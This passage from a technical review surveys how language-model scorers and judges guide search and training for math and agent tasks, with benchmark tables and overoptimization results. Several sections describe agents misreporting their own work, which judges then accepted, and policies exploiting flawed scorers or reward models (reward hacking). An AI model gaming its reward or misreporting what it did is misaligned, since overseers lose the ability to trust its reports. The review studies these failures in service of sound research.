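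Cinquin and colleagues' scorer was trained on two of the 23 problem sets used in the test, so most of the test differed from its training data. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* took both its training labels and part of its test from PRM800K. A scorer is likely to be more reliable on problems similar to its training data, which would favour tree search.

Whether beam search beats independent attempts also depends on the budget and the measure of success. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the two by counting the problems for which at least one finished solution was right. They used two 7-billion-parameter policies and scorers trained on outcomes or on step labels. With one finished solution, beam search was ahead, in some cases by more than 20 points. Independent attempts overtook it as the number of solutions grew,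 and with 32 they were ahead by about 5 to 30 points.

The reversal was strongest on the hardest level of MATH, where search should be most useful. Beam search with the outcome-trained scorer was 7.0 points ahead with one solution and 23.9 points behind with 32. When the models had not trained on that level, it was 32.8 points behind. Yu and colleagues checked the failed searches by completing the partial solutions several times. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the scorer had at some point dropped every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

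Their measure favours independent attempts, however, because it assumes that someone can recognise the right solution among the 32. Many independent attempts may be the better choice when a program can test the results, as in some software tasks, but they could lose much of their advantage if only the same imperfect scorer is available to pick the final solution.

Wei and colleagues nevertheless recommend tree search for tasks with a reliable final check, where studies commonly report gains of 10% to 40% over a single attempt. Their recommendation is compatible with Yu and colleagues' result because Monte Carlo tree search, unlike beam search, can use checked results to return to a neglected branch.

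The policy's strength may be another factor. Search helped a Mistral-7B policy that solved about a third of MATH problems, but not a Qwen2.5-Math policy that already solved 88% with best-of-eight. None of these studies varies the policy, the scorer's familiarity with the problems, and the search budget separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

### Experiments on agents

Few experiments of this kind involve agents, and the studies below don't set the scorer's error rate directly as Chen and colleagues did. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) is the closest match to the mathematics comparisons. Its agent used GPT-4.1 to answer the 165 questions of the GAIA validation set, which require searching the web and reading files. The agent generated four candidates at a time, and a prompted judge either scored them or compared them side by side. Without searching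 over candidates, the agent solved 55.8% of the tasks.

| Search | Judge scores candidates | Judge compares candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four complete attempts | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Best of four options at each step | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Beam search | 53.9% | 57.0% |
| Several separate beam searches | 50.9% | 55.8% |

The searches rank in the same order in both columns, and that order resembles Chen and colleagues' results with an inaccurate scorer. The more elaborate searches did worst, and with separate scores they did worse than no search. Best-of-four beat beam search by only ten tasks in the right-hand column, so the ranking is tentative. Comparing candidates improved the results of every search.

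*Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared beam search with Monte Carlo tree search on WebArena, using the same environment and prompts. It also varied what counted as a step. In one version, each branch was a single action, such as a click. In the other, each branch was a subplan, such as "filter results by price", which the agent carried out with as many actions as it needed.

| Search | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5-mini |
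|---|---|---|
| Beam search over actions | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| Tree search over actions | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| Beam search over subplans | 34.8% | 50.0% |
| Tree search over subplans | 38.8% | 55.3% |

The two algorithms were practically equal when searching over single actions, although the results for individual websites suggest that tree search had a small lead with Qwen. Tree search was four to five points ahead when searching over subplans. Part of this lead may come from the full method's ability to rewrite failed subplans, since removing that feature in a separate test lowered success from 51.5% to 49.0%.

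The scorer in *Plan-MCTS* multiplies two judgements: whether the agent completed the subplan (0 or 1) and how much progress it has made towards the goal (0 to 1). When the scorer used only the completion judgement, success fell from 51.5% to 47.6%, because the agent got stuck in loops of subplans that it could complete but that brought it no closer to the goal. Larger budgets improved the search over subplans but hardly improved the search over actions. A subplan may be easier to judge than a click, and a plan made of subplans needs fewer judgements.

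*TSR* (2026) used no learned scorer. It used search to find good attempts for training an agent and judged them only by the true reward. On WebShop, beam search led to a higher reward than best-of-N in 18.9% of matched cases and a lower one in 9.2%, and the rest were ties. On the puzzle game FrozenLake, the figures were 23.2% and 15.1%. These results fit the view that branching helps when the scores are reliable, although beam search also used more computation in this comparison.

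Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, kept the agent and the scorer fixed and varied the scorer's input. The agent, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, proposed four actions at each step in 274 games of ALFWorld. The scorer, a value model, then scored either a prediction of the situation each action would lead to or the real result from a copy of the game.

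| How the agent chose among four actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9% |
| Value model, with predictions by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Value model, with predictions by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Value model, with real results | 70.4% |

The gain of 13.5 points with real results is surprising because the value model ranked only 57% of pairs of actions correctly, and a model that far below the 90% standard should have been nearly useless.

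Several things can explain this. Gao and colleagues judged which action was better by running three continuations of each, which is a very noisy test. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, even a perfect scorer would agree with the test in only 63% of the pairs where the continuations give different results. Many of the mistakes were probably also harmless, since the value model's scores for the two actions typically differed by only 0.008. The model ranked 71% of pairs correctly when the gap between its scores was in the top quarter, and 11 of the 12 pairs where one action always succeeded and the other never did. An agent in ALFWorld can also usually undo a poor choice.

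Average pairwise accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to a scorer's usefulness, because it counts a trivial mistake as heavily as one that ruins the task. However, the experiment tested only choosing the next action, not deeper search or choosing among complete attempts.

Results from mathematics apply to agents only in part, because an agent's action, unlike a step in a written proof, can reveal facts that neither the policy nor the scorer had before. When Gao and colleagues hid newly revealed objects from the value model, the success rate fell from 70.4% to 59.1%. The trained world model exactly predicted 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of those that revealed new objects. A scorer for agents may therefore do better if it can wait for the result of an action.

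Acting on a score in the middle of a task can also have a drawback that doesn't arise when a search drops part of a written solution. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compared two ideal systems with perfect knowledge. One intervened in exactly those attempts that would otherwise have failed. The other let two attempts finish and chose the better one, and its success rate was 6 to 11 points higher. More accurate prediction can't close that gap, because intervening doesn't always make a failing attempt succeed. Choosing among finished attempts also has a limit. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), additional attempts made it more likely that at least one was right, but the agents often failed to pick it.

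## Tests of scorers against labelled agent trajectories

Labelled trajectories test a scorer more directly than an agent's success rate does, because any gain in success rate also depends on the policy, the search method and the tasks. Researchers record what agents did, label which steps or attempts were good, and count how often the scores match the labels.

### Choosing between two actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 pairs of actions, one right and one wrong, taken from four existing tests of tool use. The scorer reads the history, the tool descriptions and both actions, and must pick the action that will help to finish the task. Random guessing would be right half the time.

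The wrong actions come from real mistakes by models. In some tasks, a model follows a reference solution up to a certain step and then proposes its own next action. If the tool or the main arguments differ from the reference, the proposal becomes the wrong action in a pair. In other tasks, a model attempts the whole task, and a second model reads the failed attempts, finds the first wrong step and writes a correction.

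A reference solution is rarely the only valid one, so some actions labelled "wrong" could be good. To catch these, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 whether the right action was strictly better. They kept a pair if all three answers were yes and dropped it if all three were no, and people checked some of the disputed pairs. In a sample of 100 pairs that had passed through the models, people agreed with the result for 96.

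One pair from BFCL, a test of function calling, shows how small the difference between a right and a wrong action can be. A user asks an agent to find all files with "test" in their names and copy them into a folder called backup_tests. After the agent finds the files, the wrong action calls the copy command with their full paths. That would work on most computers, but according to the tool's description, this copy command accepts only names in the current folder. The right action changes to the correct folder first.

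Li and colleagues used more than half of the pairs to train their own scorers, all based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. These training pairs came only from ToolSandbox and BFCL. The table gives accuracy on the remaining pairs.

| Scorer | GTA | ToolTalk | ToolSandbox | BFCL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5% | 93.0% | 70.0% | 45.9% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 82.5% | 83.7% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
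| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion | 52.0% | 64.0% | 43.4% | 37.5% | 49.2% |
| Best mathematics scorer | 41.5% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 45.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5% | 66.2% | 37.8% | 30.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on labelled pairs | 38.1% | 65.1% | 77.7% | 47.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, also trained by reinforcement | 84.7% | 73.3% | 70.0% | 86.4% | 78.6% |

Scorers built for mathematics or the web do no better than guessing on average, so skill at judging steps does not carry over easily to other kinds of task. Web-Shepherd improved web agents considerably in the trials described earlier, but it relies on checklists of subgoals, which are little help in judging details such as which folder a copy command should start from.

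The specialised model's lead comes entirely from BFCL, where it had similar pairs to train on. On the other three sets it averages 76%, compared with about 85% for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Reinforcement learning still helped it on unfamiliar tasks. Across GTA and ToolTalk, its accuracy fell from 65% to 52% after training on labelled pairs alone, and rose to 79% after reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for picking the right action after reasoning about both options.

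On BFCL, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 score at chance level. The untrained Qwen3-4B scores 30%, well below chance, so it systematically prefers the wrong action. In the copying case, the wrong action directly attempts what the user asked, while the right one looks like a detour, which may explain these unexpected results. The labels may also be faulty, because GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 score at chance on pairs they helped to verify. Many BFCL pairs may have been among the disputed ones, or the models may have agreed too readily when the verification question already named the better action.

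Li and colleagues also used the scorers to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Scorers with higher accuracy on the pairs improved the agent more, and those below 50% often made it worse. This fits Yano and colleagues' result that a second candidate helps only if the selection error is below one half. The link between accuracy and improvement is good evidence that the pairs measure something useful, although this test and the pairs drew tasks from the same two sources.

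### Labelling every step

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories. Five models, from a small Qwen3 to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks involve searching for answers (HotpotQA and GAIA), calling tools in sequence (BFCL) and serving customers (τ²-bench). The scorer reads a complete trajectory and labels each step as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1).

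Many of the labels come from an error-propagation rule, which gives −1 to steps that depend on an earlier mistake. Suppose the trip-booking agent misreads the departure date at step three of twelve, then searches for, compares and pays for flights on that date. These later steps would be sensible if the date were right, but they all get −1. The rule denies credit for competent work based on a false premise, but it also lets one mistake determine ten labels.

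A scorer can therefore label most steps correctly without finding the cause of a failure. If it flags the wrong date only at step five, it still gets ten of the twelve steps right, or 83%. Fan and colleagues also measured how often a scorer finds the exact step of the first error. They counted a scorer as correct on an error-free trajectory if it flagged nothing.

| Scorer | Steps labelled correctly | First error located |
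|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |

Judging by the shares published for each group of tasks, about 63% of the steps are helpful, so a scorer that approved every step would get roughly 63% of the labels right. GPT-5.2 does only somewhat better, and the last two models do worse.

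The top score may be near the limit of what the labels can support. Annotators could see labels suggested by three language models but were told to check every step themselves. To test whether the suggestions had biased them, Fan and colleagues had a different group relabel 100 trajectories without suggestions. The new labels matched the old ones on 84% of steps. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not one of the three models, scores close to that. There is no comparable human figure for locating the first error.

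Most of the scorers' mistakes are unwarranted approvals. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B both gave +1 too often, and for Qwen3-30B this was the main reason for its lower accuracy. They overlooked small factual errors buried in long text, breaches of the rules the agent was supposed to follow, and failed actions that the agent repeated unchanged. They also sometimes scored steps too low because they invented restrictions that weren't in the task. Approval bias is particularly harmful when a system uses the scorer as a filter, because how good the selected plans can be depends mostly on how many bad plans pass.

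Neutral steps are the hardest kind for both models, which often label them as helpful. Fan and colleagues suggest that a neutral step's worth often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent does or doesn't use a page that it opened. Yet they instruct the scorers to judge each step only by what the agent knew at the time. Under that rule, the distinction between a promising search and an idle one is partly subjective. Neutral steps make up only 3% to 10% of the steps in each group of trajectories, so these confusions hardly affect overall accuracy. They could matter more in a search that builds plans step by step, since a scorer that can't tell neutral steps from helpful ones won't penalize an agent for taking steps that make no progress.

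### Choosing attempts by their step labels

Fan and colleagues then tested whether step labels help choose among eight attempts at a GAIA question. The simplest rule selects the first attempt that the scorer judges successful. A second rule selects the attempt with the largest share of helpful steps. The combined rule keeps the attempts judged successful, then uses the step labels to choose among them.

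| Scorer | First judged successful | Largest share of helpful steps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

These rows must be scorers, although the paper labels them "Generator", which suggests that each model produced its own eight attempts. Another table in the paper repeats three of the combined results under the heading "Step Evaluator". The paper also gives only one figure for majority voting (49.1%) and one for a perfect selector (77.4%), and these would differ from row to row if each model had produced its own attempts.

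Every percentage is a multiple of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 questions. If so, the best selector solved 34, majority voting 26 and a perfect selector 41. The eight-question advantage over majority voting is encouraging but probably overstates what a developer could expect, because it is the best result from twenty combinations of scorer and rule (the paper also tried counting helpful steps). The combined rule beat the first rule with all five scorers, by one to eight questions, but beat majority voting with only three of them.

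A system that scores attempts only by their share of helpful steps can favour those that end early. Among the agents that produced the labelled trajectories, the smallest had the lowest success rate but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks and so had less time to make mistakes. Scoring by the number of helpful steps can instead favour longer attempts. Checking for success first removes some of the attempts that either measure would score too highly.

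Scorers that labelled steps more accurately did not always choose better attempts. On the GAIA steps, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning labelled 60.2% correctly and Gemini 3 Flash 73.8%, yet DeepSeek chose better attempts. Its lead in choosing attempts was only three questions, which may be chance. Without the error-propagation rule in the scorer's instructions, DeepSeek with reasoning lost seven questions and Gemini lost three, while DeepSeek without reasoning gained two. Fan and colleagues conclude that the rule helps only scorers that can reliably follow an error's consequences, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three scorers.

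### Comparing whole trajectories

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, test scorers on Plan-RewardBench, their set of 1,171 pairs of complete trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair are attempts at the same task with the same tools, and the scorer has to identify the better one. Prompted judges see each pair in both orders so that a habit of choosing the first option can't help them.

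The pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, refusal of harmful requests, and tasks where the available tools don't help or the necessary tool is missing. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by several models. The rest contain errors added on purpose. A program might swap an item or drop a constraint, or a model might make a small edit to a good trajectory without changing its style, so that the scorer can't reject it for being longer or untidier.

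Language models also made the labels. A panel gave each trajectory three scores from 1 to 5, with a further review where the scores conflicted, and a separate comparison had to confirm which trajectory in each pair was better. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for refusals on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measures how well the two people agreed with each other, not with the panel, although Wang and colleagues take it as confirmation of the labels.

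| Scorer | Hard multi-turn planning (73 pairs) | Error recovery (361) | Refusals (51) | Useless or missing tools (275) | Average of all seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.5% | 67.3% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% | 68.5% |
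| Qwen3-4B | 60.2% | 68.7% | 57.4% | 60.3% | 67.4% |

Qwen-Plus has the best average, 69.96%, but results vary widely between tasks. GPT-5 is the best at recognising proper refusals but no better than chance on hard multi-turn planning, where a model with 4 billion parameters beats it by 14 points. INF-ORM, a trained reward model that scores each trajectory separately, is nearly as good overall as the best prompted judge.

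The origin of the trajectories may have influenced this ranking. Some of the models under test helped generate the trajectories, though none of the models on the labelling panel did. Qwen-Plus produced some of the attempts, and GPT-5 wrote some of the small edits that turned good trajectories into bad ones. If models score their own writing higher, GPT-5 would be at a disadvantage on the pairs it edited. The hard planning group has only 73 pairs, so a few dozen such cases could make a large difference.

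Wang and colleagues describe four recurring patterns in the scorers' mistakes:

- Misplaced safety priorities. Scorers preferred an agent that declined a harmful request by claiming to lack the tools over one that declined on principle. After a long series of harmless turns, they also often failed to penalise a harmful final step.
- Missed changes of constraint. When a user changes the request halfway through, weak scorers reward the agent for completing the original plan. If the traveller moves the trip from May to June, a flawless booking for May can still win.
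- Reward for needless tool use. Scorers marked down direct answers and favoured agents that called tools they didn't need, as if more activity meant more help.
- Credit for blind retries. Scorers rewarded an agent for trying again after an error, even when it repeated the same failed call, and did not reliably prefer an agent that had worked out what was wrong.

In all four cases, the scorer rewards visible effort or accumulated progress and gives too little weight to whether the latest action makes sense. An agent trained with the same scorer could learn to exploit each of these patterns.

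Even a scorer that picks the better trajectory only 70% of the time can be useful. Wang and colleagues had a Qwen3-32B agent attempt each task in a newer version of BFCL four times, then had several scorers pick one of the attempts. Random choice scored 49.3, Qwen-Plus 55.1 and a perfect selector 61.5, so Qwen-Plus achieved nearly half of the possible gain. Llama 3.2, which had scored 50.7% on the Plan-RewardBench pairs, reached 49.4, barely above random choice. Choosing among the four attempts is probably easier than judging the Plan-RewardBench pairs, because those include many near misses, whereas ordinary attempts often differ more obviously.

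### Accuracy on long trajectories

A scorer for agents has to read much more than a scorer for mathematics, and both sets of human or model labels suggest that scorers do worse on longer trajectories. On the longest quarter of trajectories in each part of AgentProcessBench, accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower for step labels and 11 to 22 points lower for locating the first error. Gemini 3 Flash stayed fairly accurate on long trajectories with reasoning but did poorly without it.

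Part of this decline has little to do with reading ability. A thirty-step trajectory has more places for the first error than a five-step one, so the exact step is harder to guess by chance. In three of the four task groups, failed attempts, which usually contain an error, are also longer than successful ones.

Wang and colleagues report a larger effect of input length. Accuracy was stable for inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several scorers did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for prompted judges, probably because they have to read both trajectories at once. It fell more gradually for models that score one trajectory at a time.

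The collapse probably rests on very few pairs. The longest trajectory in the set has fewer than 30,000 tokens, and the averages for the seven groups range from about 1,200 to 6,500, so a pair seldom reaches 32,000. When length is measured in turns instead, prompted judges were more accurate on longer pairs, with 65.8% right for pairs with more than thirty turns against 60.2% for pairs with up to five. The models that score each trajectory separately fell from 56.8% to 52.0%. Length is also confounded with subject matter, because the pairs about useless or missing tools are both short and difficult. A clean test would add harmless steps to the same trajectory and change nothing else.

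### Judging whether an attempt succeeded

Language-model judges also make mistakes on finished attempts, which ought to be easier to judge than individual steps. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by web agents and recorded whether each had succeeded, caused side effects or gone round in circles. None of the 12 language-model judges tested had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts each judge called successful had failed.

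The judges often accepted the agent's own account. One agent was asked to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. Side effects were even harder to identify. Only about 7% of those reported by a judge based on GPT-4o mini were real.

The official checking programs have the opposite fault and accepted only 56% of the attempts that the experts considered successful. In one case, the agent had answered with a full sentence where the program required just "Acadia National Park". Many of the scorers in earlier sections were trained on rewards from such programs, so on websites like these, some of their training labels would have marked good attempts as failures.

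A high detection rate can also be misleading. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk with a scripted agent that always acts correctly, then inserted one fault into each of 300 copies of its runs, so every faulty run has an exact label and a matching clean run. In one type of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking whether the customer is eligible, but its reply to the customer stays the same.

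Four types of fault leave the agent's reply unchanged, so a judge given only the request and the reply cannot detect them. A 14-billion-parameter judge given only this information still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, and it flagged the matching clean runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. A smaller judge with the same instructions flagged 99% of the faults, but also every clean run.

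The models were small and older and the faults were simple, so the near-perfect result would probably not hold for a real agent's mistakes. When Mohammadi added a false promise to the reply, the step-checking judge always caught one of the four invented sentences but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases. Approval bias is also not universal, since the smaller judge tended to reject instead. A test that presents pairs exposes both biases, because a scorer that approves or rejects everything can't tell the two candidates apart.

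### Model-made labels and fixed recordings

Language models helped make the labels in ToolPRMBench and Plan-RewardBench, and suggested labels to the annotators of AgentProcessBench. Random errors in the labels would lower every scorer's result by a few points. Errors that a scorer shares with the labelling model are worse, because they are marked as correct. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns of a related circularity when developers train a system on one judge's rewards and then evaluate it with a judge from the same family.

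An environment that records the effect of every action could remove the need for a labelling model. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites that keep such records, with 1,800 tasks. Behind each page, a program tracks which items the agent has opened, what it has been able to read and what it has changed. The records revealed differences between agents that success rates alone don't show. Two small web agents, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, completed 37.1% and 34.4% of the tasks. UI-TARS found the right item more often (49.2% against 43.3%), but GUI-Owl was more likely to finish the task once it had found the item (78.6% against 73.9%). Researchers could also use the records to label steps for tests of scorers, but only on websites built to keep them.

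Even exact labels would not show how much a mistake mattered, because recorded trajectories are fixed and nobody has continued the attempt from the alternative step. In the copying case, the agent might get an error message, change folders and copy the files on its next try. The wrong action would then have almost the same value as the right one, and a scorer trained to predict success could reasonably rate them as equal and still be marked wrong. Paying for the wrong flight would also count as one error, although it could matter much more.

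Fixed recordings contain only the attempts that certain agents happened to make, not the ones a search would keep because the scorer overrates them. Near misses also make the pairs harder than ordinary choices. Accuracies of 70% to 80% on these tests therefore can't be compared directly with the 90% at which tree search became worthwhile in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

The published scores also come from models that were no longer the strongest by December 2026. More recent work has mostly retested small models. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models only to judge whether a finished attempt was right, and their accuracy at locating the first error in AgentProcessBench rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The gains were smaller than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that judging a mathematical answer usually requires checking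 every line, while an agent can fail because of something it never did, which leaves no faulty step to find. For agents that operate desktop programs, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) lists 52.0% accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on CUARewardBench, a set of recordings with labels for the most important good and bad actions. That is barely above chance, but the model is small and old, so its score is weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

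## Experiments on optimising plans or agents against the scorer

A scorer is usually less reliable in use than its accuracy on recorded trajectories suggests, because choosing plans by their scores and training an agent on those scores both favour plans that the scorer overrates. After training, an error that affects one recorded trajectory in a thousand can affect most of the agent's attempts.

Suppose an agent drafts 16 plans and only one is good. Its true quality exceeds that of the others by twice the standard deviation of the scorer's errors, which are independent and normally distributed. The scorer ranks the good plan above any particular bad plan 92% of the time, but the probability that at least one of the 15 bad plans scores higher than the good one is 41%.

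### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised responses against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell.

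For best-of-N, this curve fitted the gain in gold score:

R = d · (α − β·d), with d = √( log N − (N − 1)/N )

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence for best-of-N, α reflects the initial benefit of selection, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that benefit. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.80 at N = 8, peaks at 1.00 near N = 147 and falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it also held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d · (α − β·log d).

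Simple random noise in the proxy's score can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. A response that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and noise accounts for the other point. The score overstates the gain, but true quality still rises with it. A fall requires another kind of error, such as a flaw that the proxy consistently rewards or noise that is occasionally very large.

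Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on √(log M) fitted well across proxy sizes, label noise and optimisation methods. This curve flattens quickly, so each further improvement requires far more comparisons than the last.

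Both studies optimised finished responses, so they don't show at what point an agent's true success would begin to fall if a scorer guided each of its steps.

### Searching under the worst plausible error

In step-guided search, the scorer's errors affect which partial plans survive as well as the final choice. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses this problem for mathematics. A weak policy makes it worse by producing fewer partial solutions that can still succeed and more dead ends that might get an undeserved high score. Sampling more continuations makes it more likely that at least one can succeed, but it also adds dead ends. A wider beam reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

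Their remedy leaves the scorer alone and changes the rule for filling the beam. It assumes that similar partial solutions have similar scoring errors, so a scorer that overrates one will probably overrate its near-copies too. The search looks for the set of candidates that maximises

(sum of the scores) − B · √(sum of the similarities between all members)

where B limits how large the errors can be. The second sum counts each member's similarity to itself, which is 1, and each pair twice. Joo and Klabjan prove that the subtracted term is the largest total error the set could have under their assumption. The search therefore maximises the true total that remains in the worst case.

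Suppose two nearly identical partial solutions score 0.90 and 0.88, an unrelated one scores 0.70, and B is 0.5. Ordinary beam search with room for two keeps the near-copies. Their similarities sum to 4, so the penalty is 0.5 × √4 = 1.00, which reduces their combined score from 1.78 to 0.78. For the solutions that score 0.90 and 0.70, the similarities sum to 2, so the penalty is 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71, which reduces their combined score from 1.60 to 0.89. The robust search therefore keeps the better near-copy and the unrelated solution.

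Nobody knows the true size of the errors during a search, so the method uses a rule of thumb and sets B from how much the scores vary within each solution. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems with two small policies and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer. N is the number of solutions the system develops in parallel.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, N = 16 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, N = 64 | Phi-3.5-mini, N = 16 | Phi-3.5-mini, N = 64 |
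|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 75.2% | 76.8% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary beam search | 72.4% | 76.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Robust beam search | 76.8% | 78.8% | 63.8% | 70.2% |

Across all 16 combinations of policy, budget and problem set, robust search scored on average about 2 percentage points higher than ordinary beam search and 1.4 points higher than best-of-N. The paper's headline gain of 17–35% is relative, and the average relative gains over ordinary beam search in its results table are lower, from about 3% to 28% depending on the policy and budget. The highest of these averages depend mostly on two competition sets with only 30 problems each. On one of them, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, a relative gain of 88% from solving two or three more problems.

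The improvement is therefore modest, but running time rose by only about 0.3%. In a test on 100 problems, adding strong random noise to the scores lowered ordinary beam search's accuracy by 12.7% of its starting value, but robust search's by only 1.4%. An agent could use the same rule wherever it can consider several partial plans at once, but the experiments covered only mathematics.

### Calibrating scores and setting the number of samples

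In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) correct the scores themselves. They compared the scores of process reward models for mathematics with how often rollouts from the same point reached the right answer. The scores were too high more often than too low, particularly with weaker policies and on difficult, unfamiliar problems. In some of these cases, the scorer gave a score close to 1 at points from which the policy almost never succeeded. One likely cause is that the scorer has no information about which policy will continue the solution.

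Park and colleagues calibrate a scorer by replacing its final layer and training the scorer to predict several quantiles of the success rate. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. The scorer therefore learns to give a cautious estimate, which the true success rate should exceed about 90% of the time.

The calibrated figure can determine how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts that gives at least one success with probability C is

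N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.95, the formula gives 5 attempts if p is 0.5 and 29 if p is 0.1. If the scorer's estimate is 0.5 but the true rate is 0.1, the system stops after 5 attempts, with a 41% chance of having found a right answer. With calibrated scores, the method maintained accuracy with less computation because it drew fewer samples on easy problems. The formula also assumes that the system can recognise a right answer when it finds one.

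Calibrating a scorer doesn't necessarily improve the choice of plan. Best-of-N and beam search use only the order of the scores, so a correction that lowers every score but keeps their order doesn't change which plans are selected. A scorer calibrated on ordinary samples may still be inaccurate on the plans that a search selects, because the search picks them partly because their scores are too high.

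### Training against scorers with known errors

When a policy trains against a scorer, researchers usually have to measure the damage with another imperfect judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a task in which a program can check every reason a model gives. The paper studies explanations of decisions rather than plans, but it has the most exact measurements of how errors in a process reward affect training.

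The decisions come from access-control policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an agent's tool calls. Each request is described by ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all and find every minimal sufficient reason. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

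A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and writes a short explanation. Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall R is the share of a minimal reason's features that the explanation cites, measured on the minimal reason for which that share is highest. True quality is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or naming the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three mattered. Its recall was 1 and its precision 3/8, so its true quality was 0.55.

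The researchers trained the model against this exact reward and against seven kinds of degraded scorer:

- The outcome-only scorer checks whether the explanation names the right decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency scorer checks how far the cited features settle the decision, and doesn't penalise irrelevant ones.
- The recall-only scorer uses R and ignores P.
- The noisy scorer randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30%.
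- The coarse scorer can't distinguish between related features.
- The outdated scorer uses a version of the policy with one rule missing.
- The judge is a Claude Haiku model that reads the explanation and lists the features it cites.

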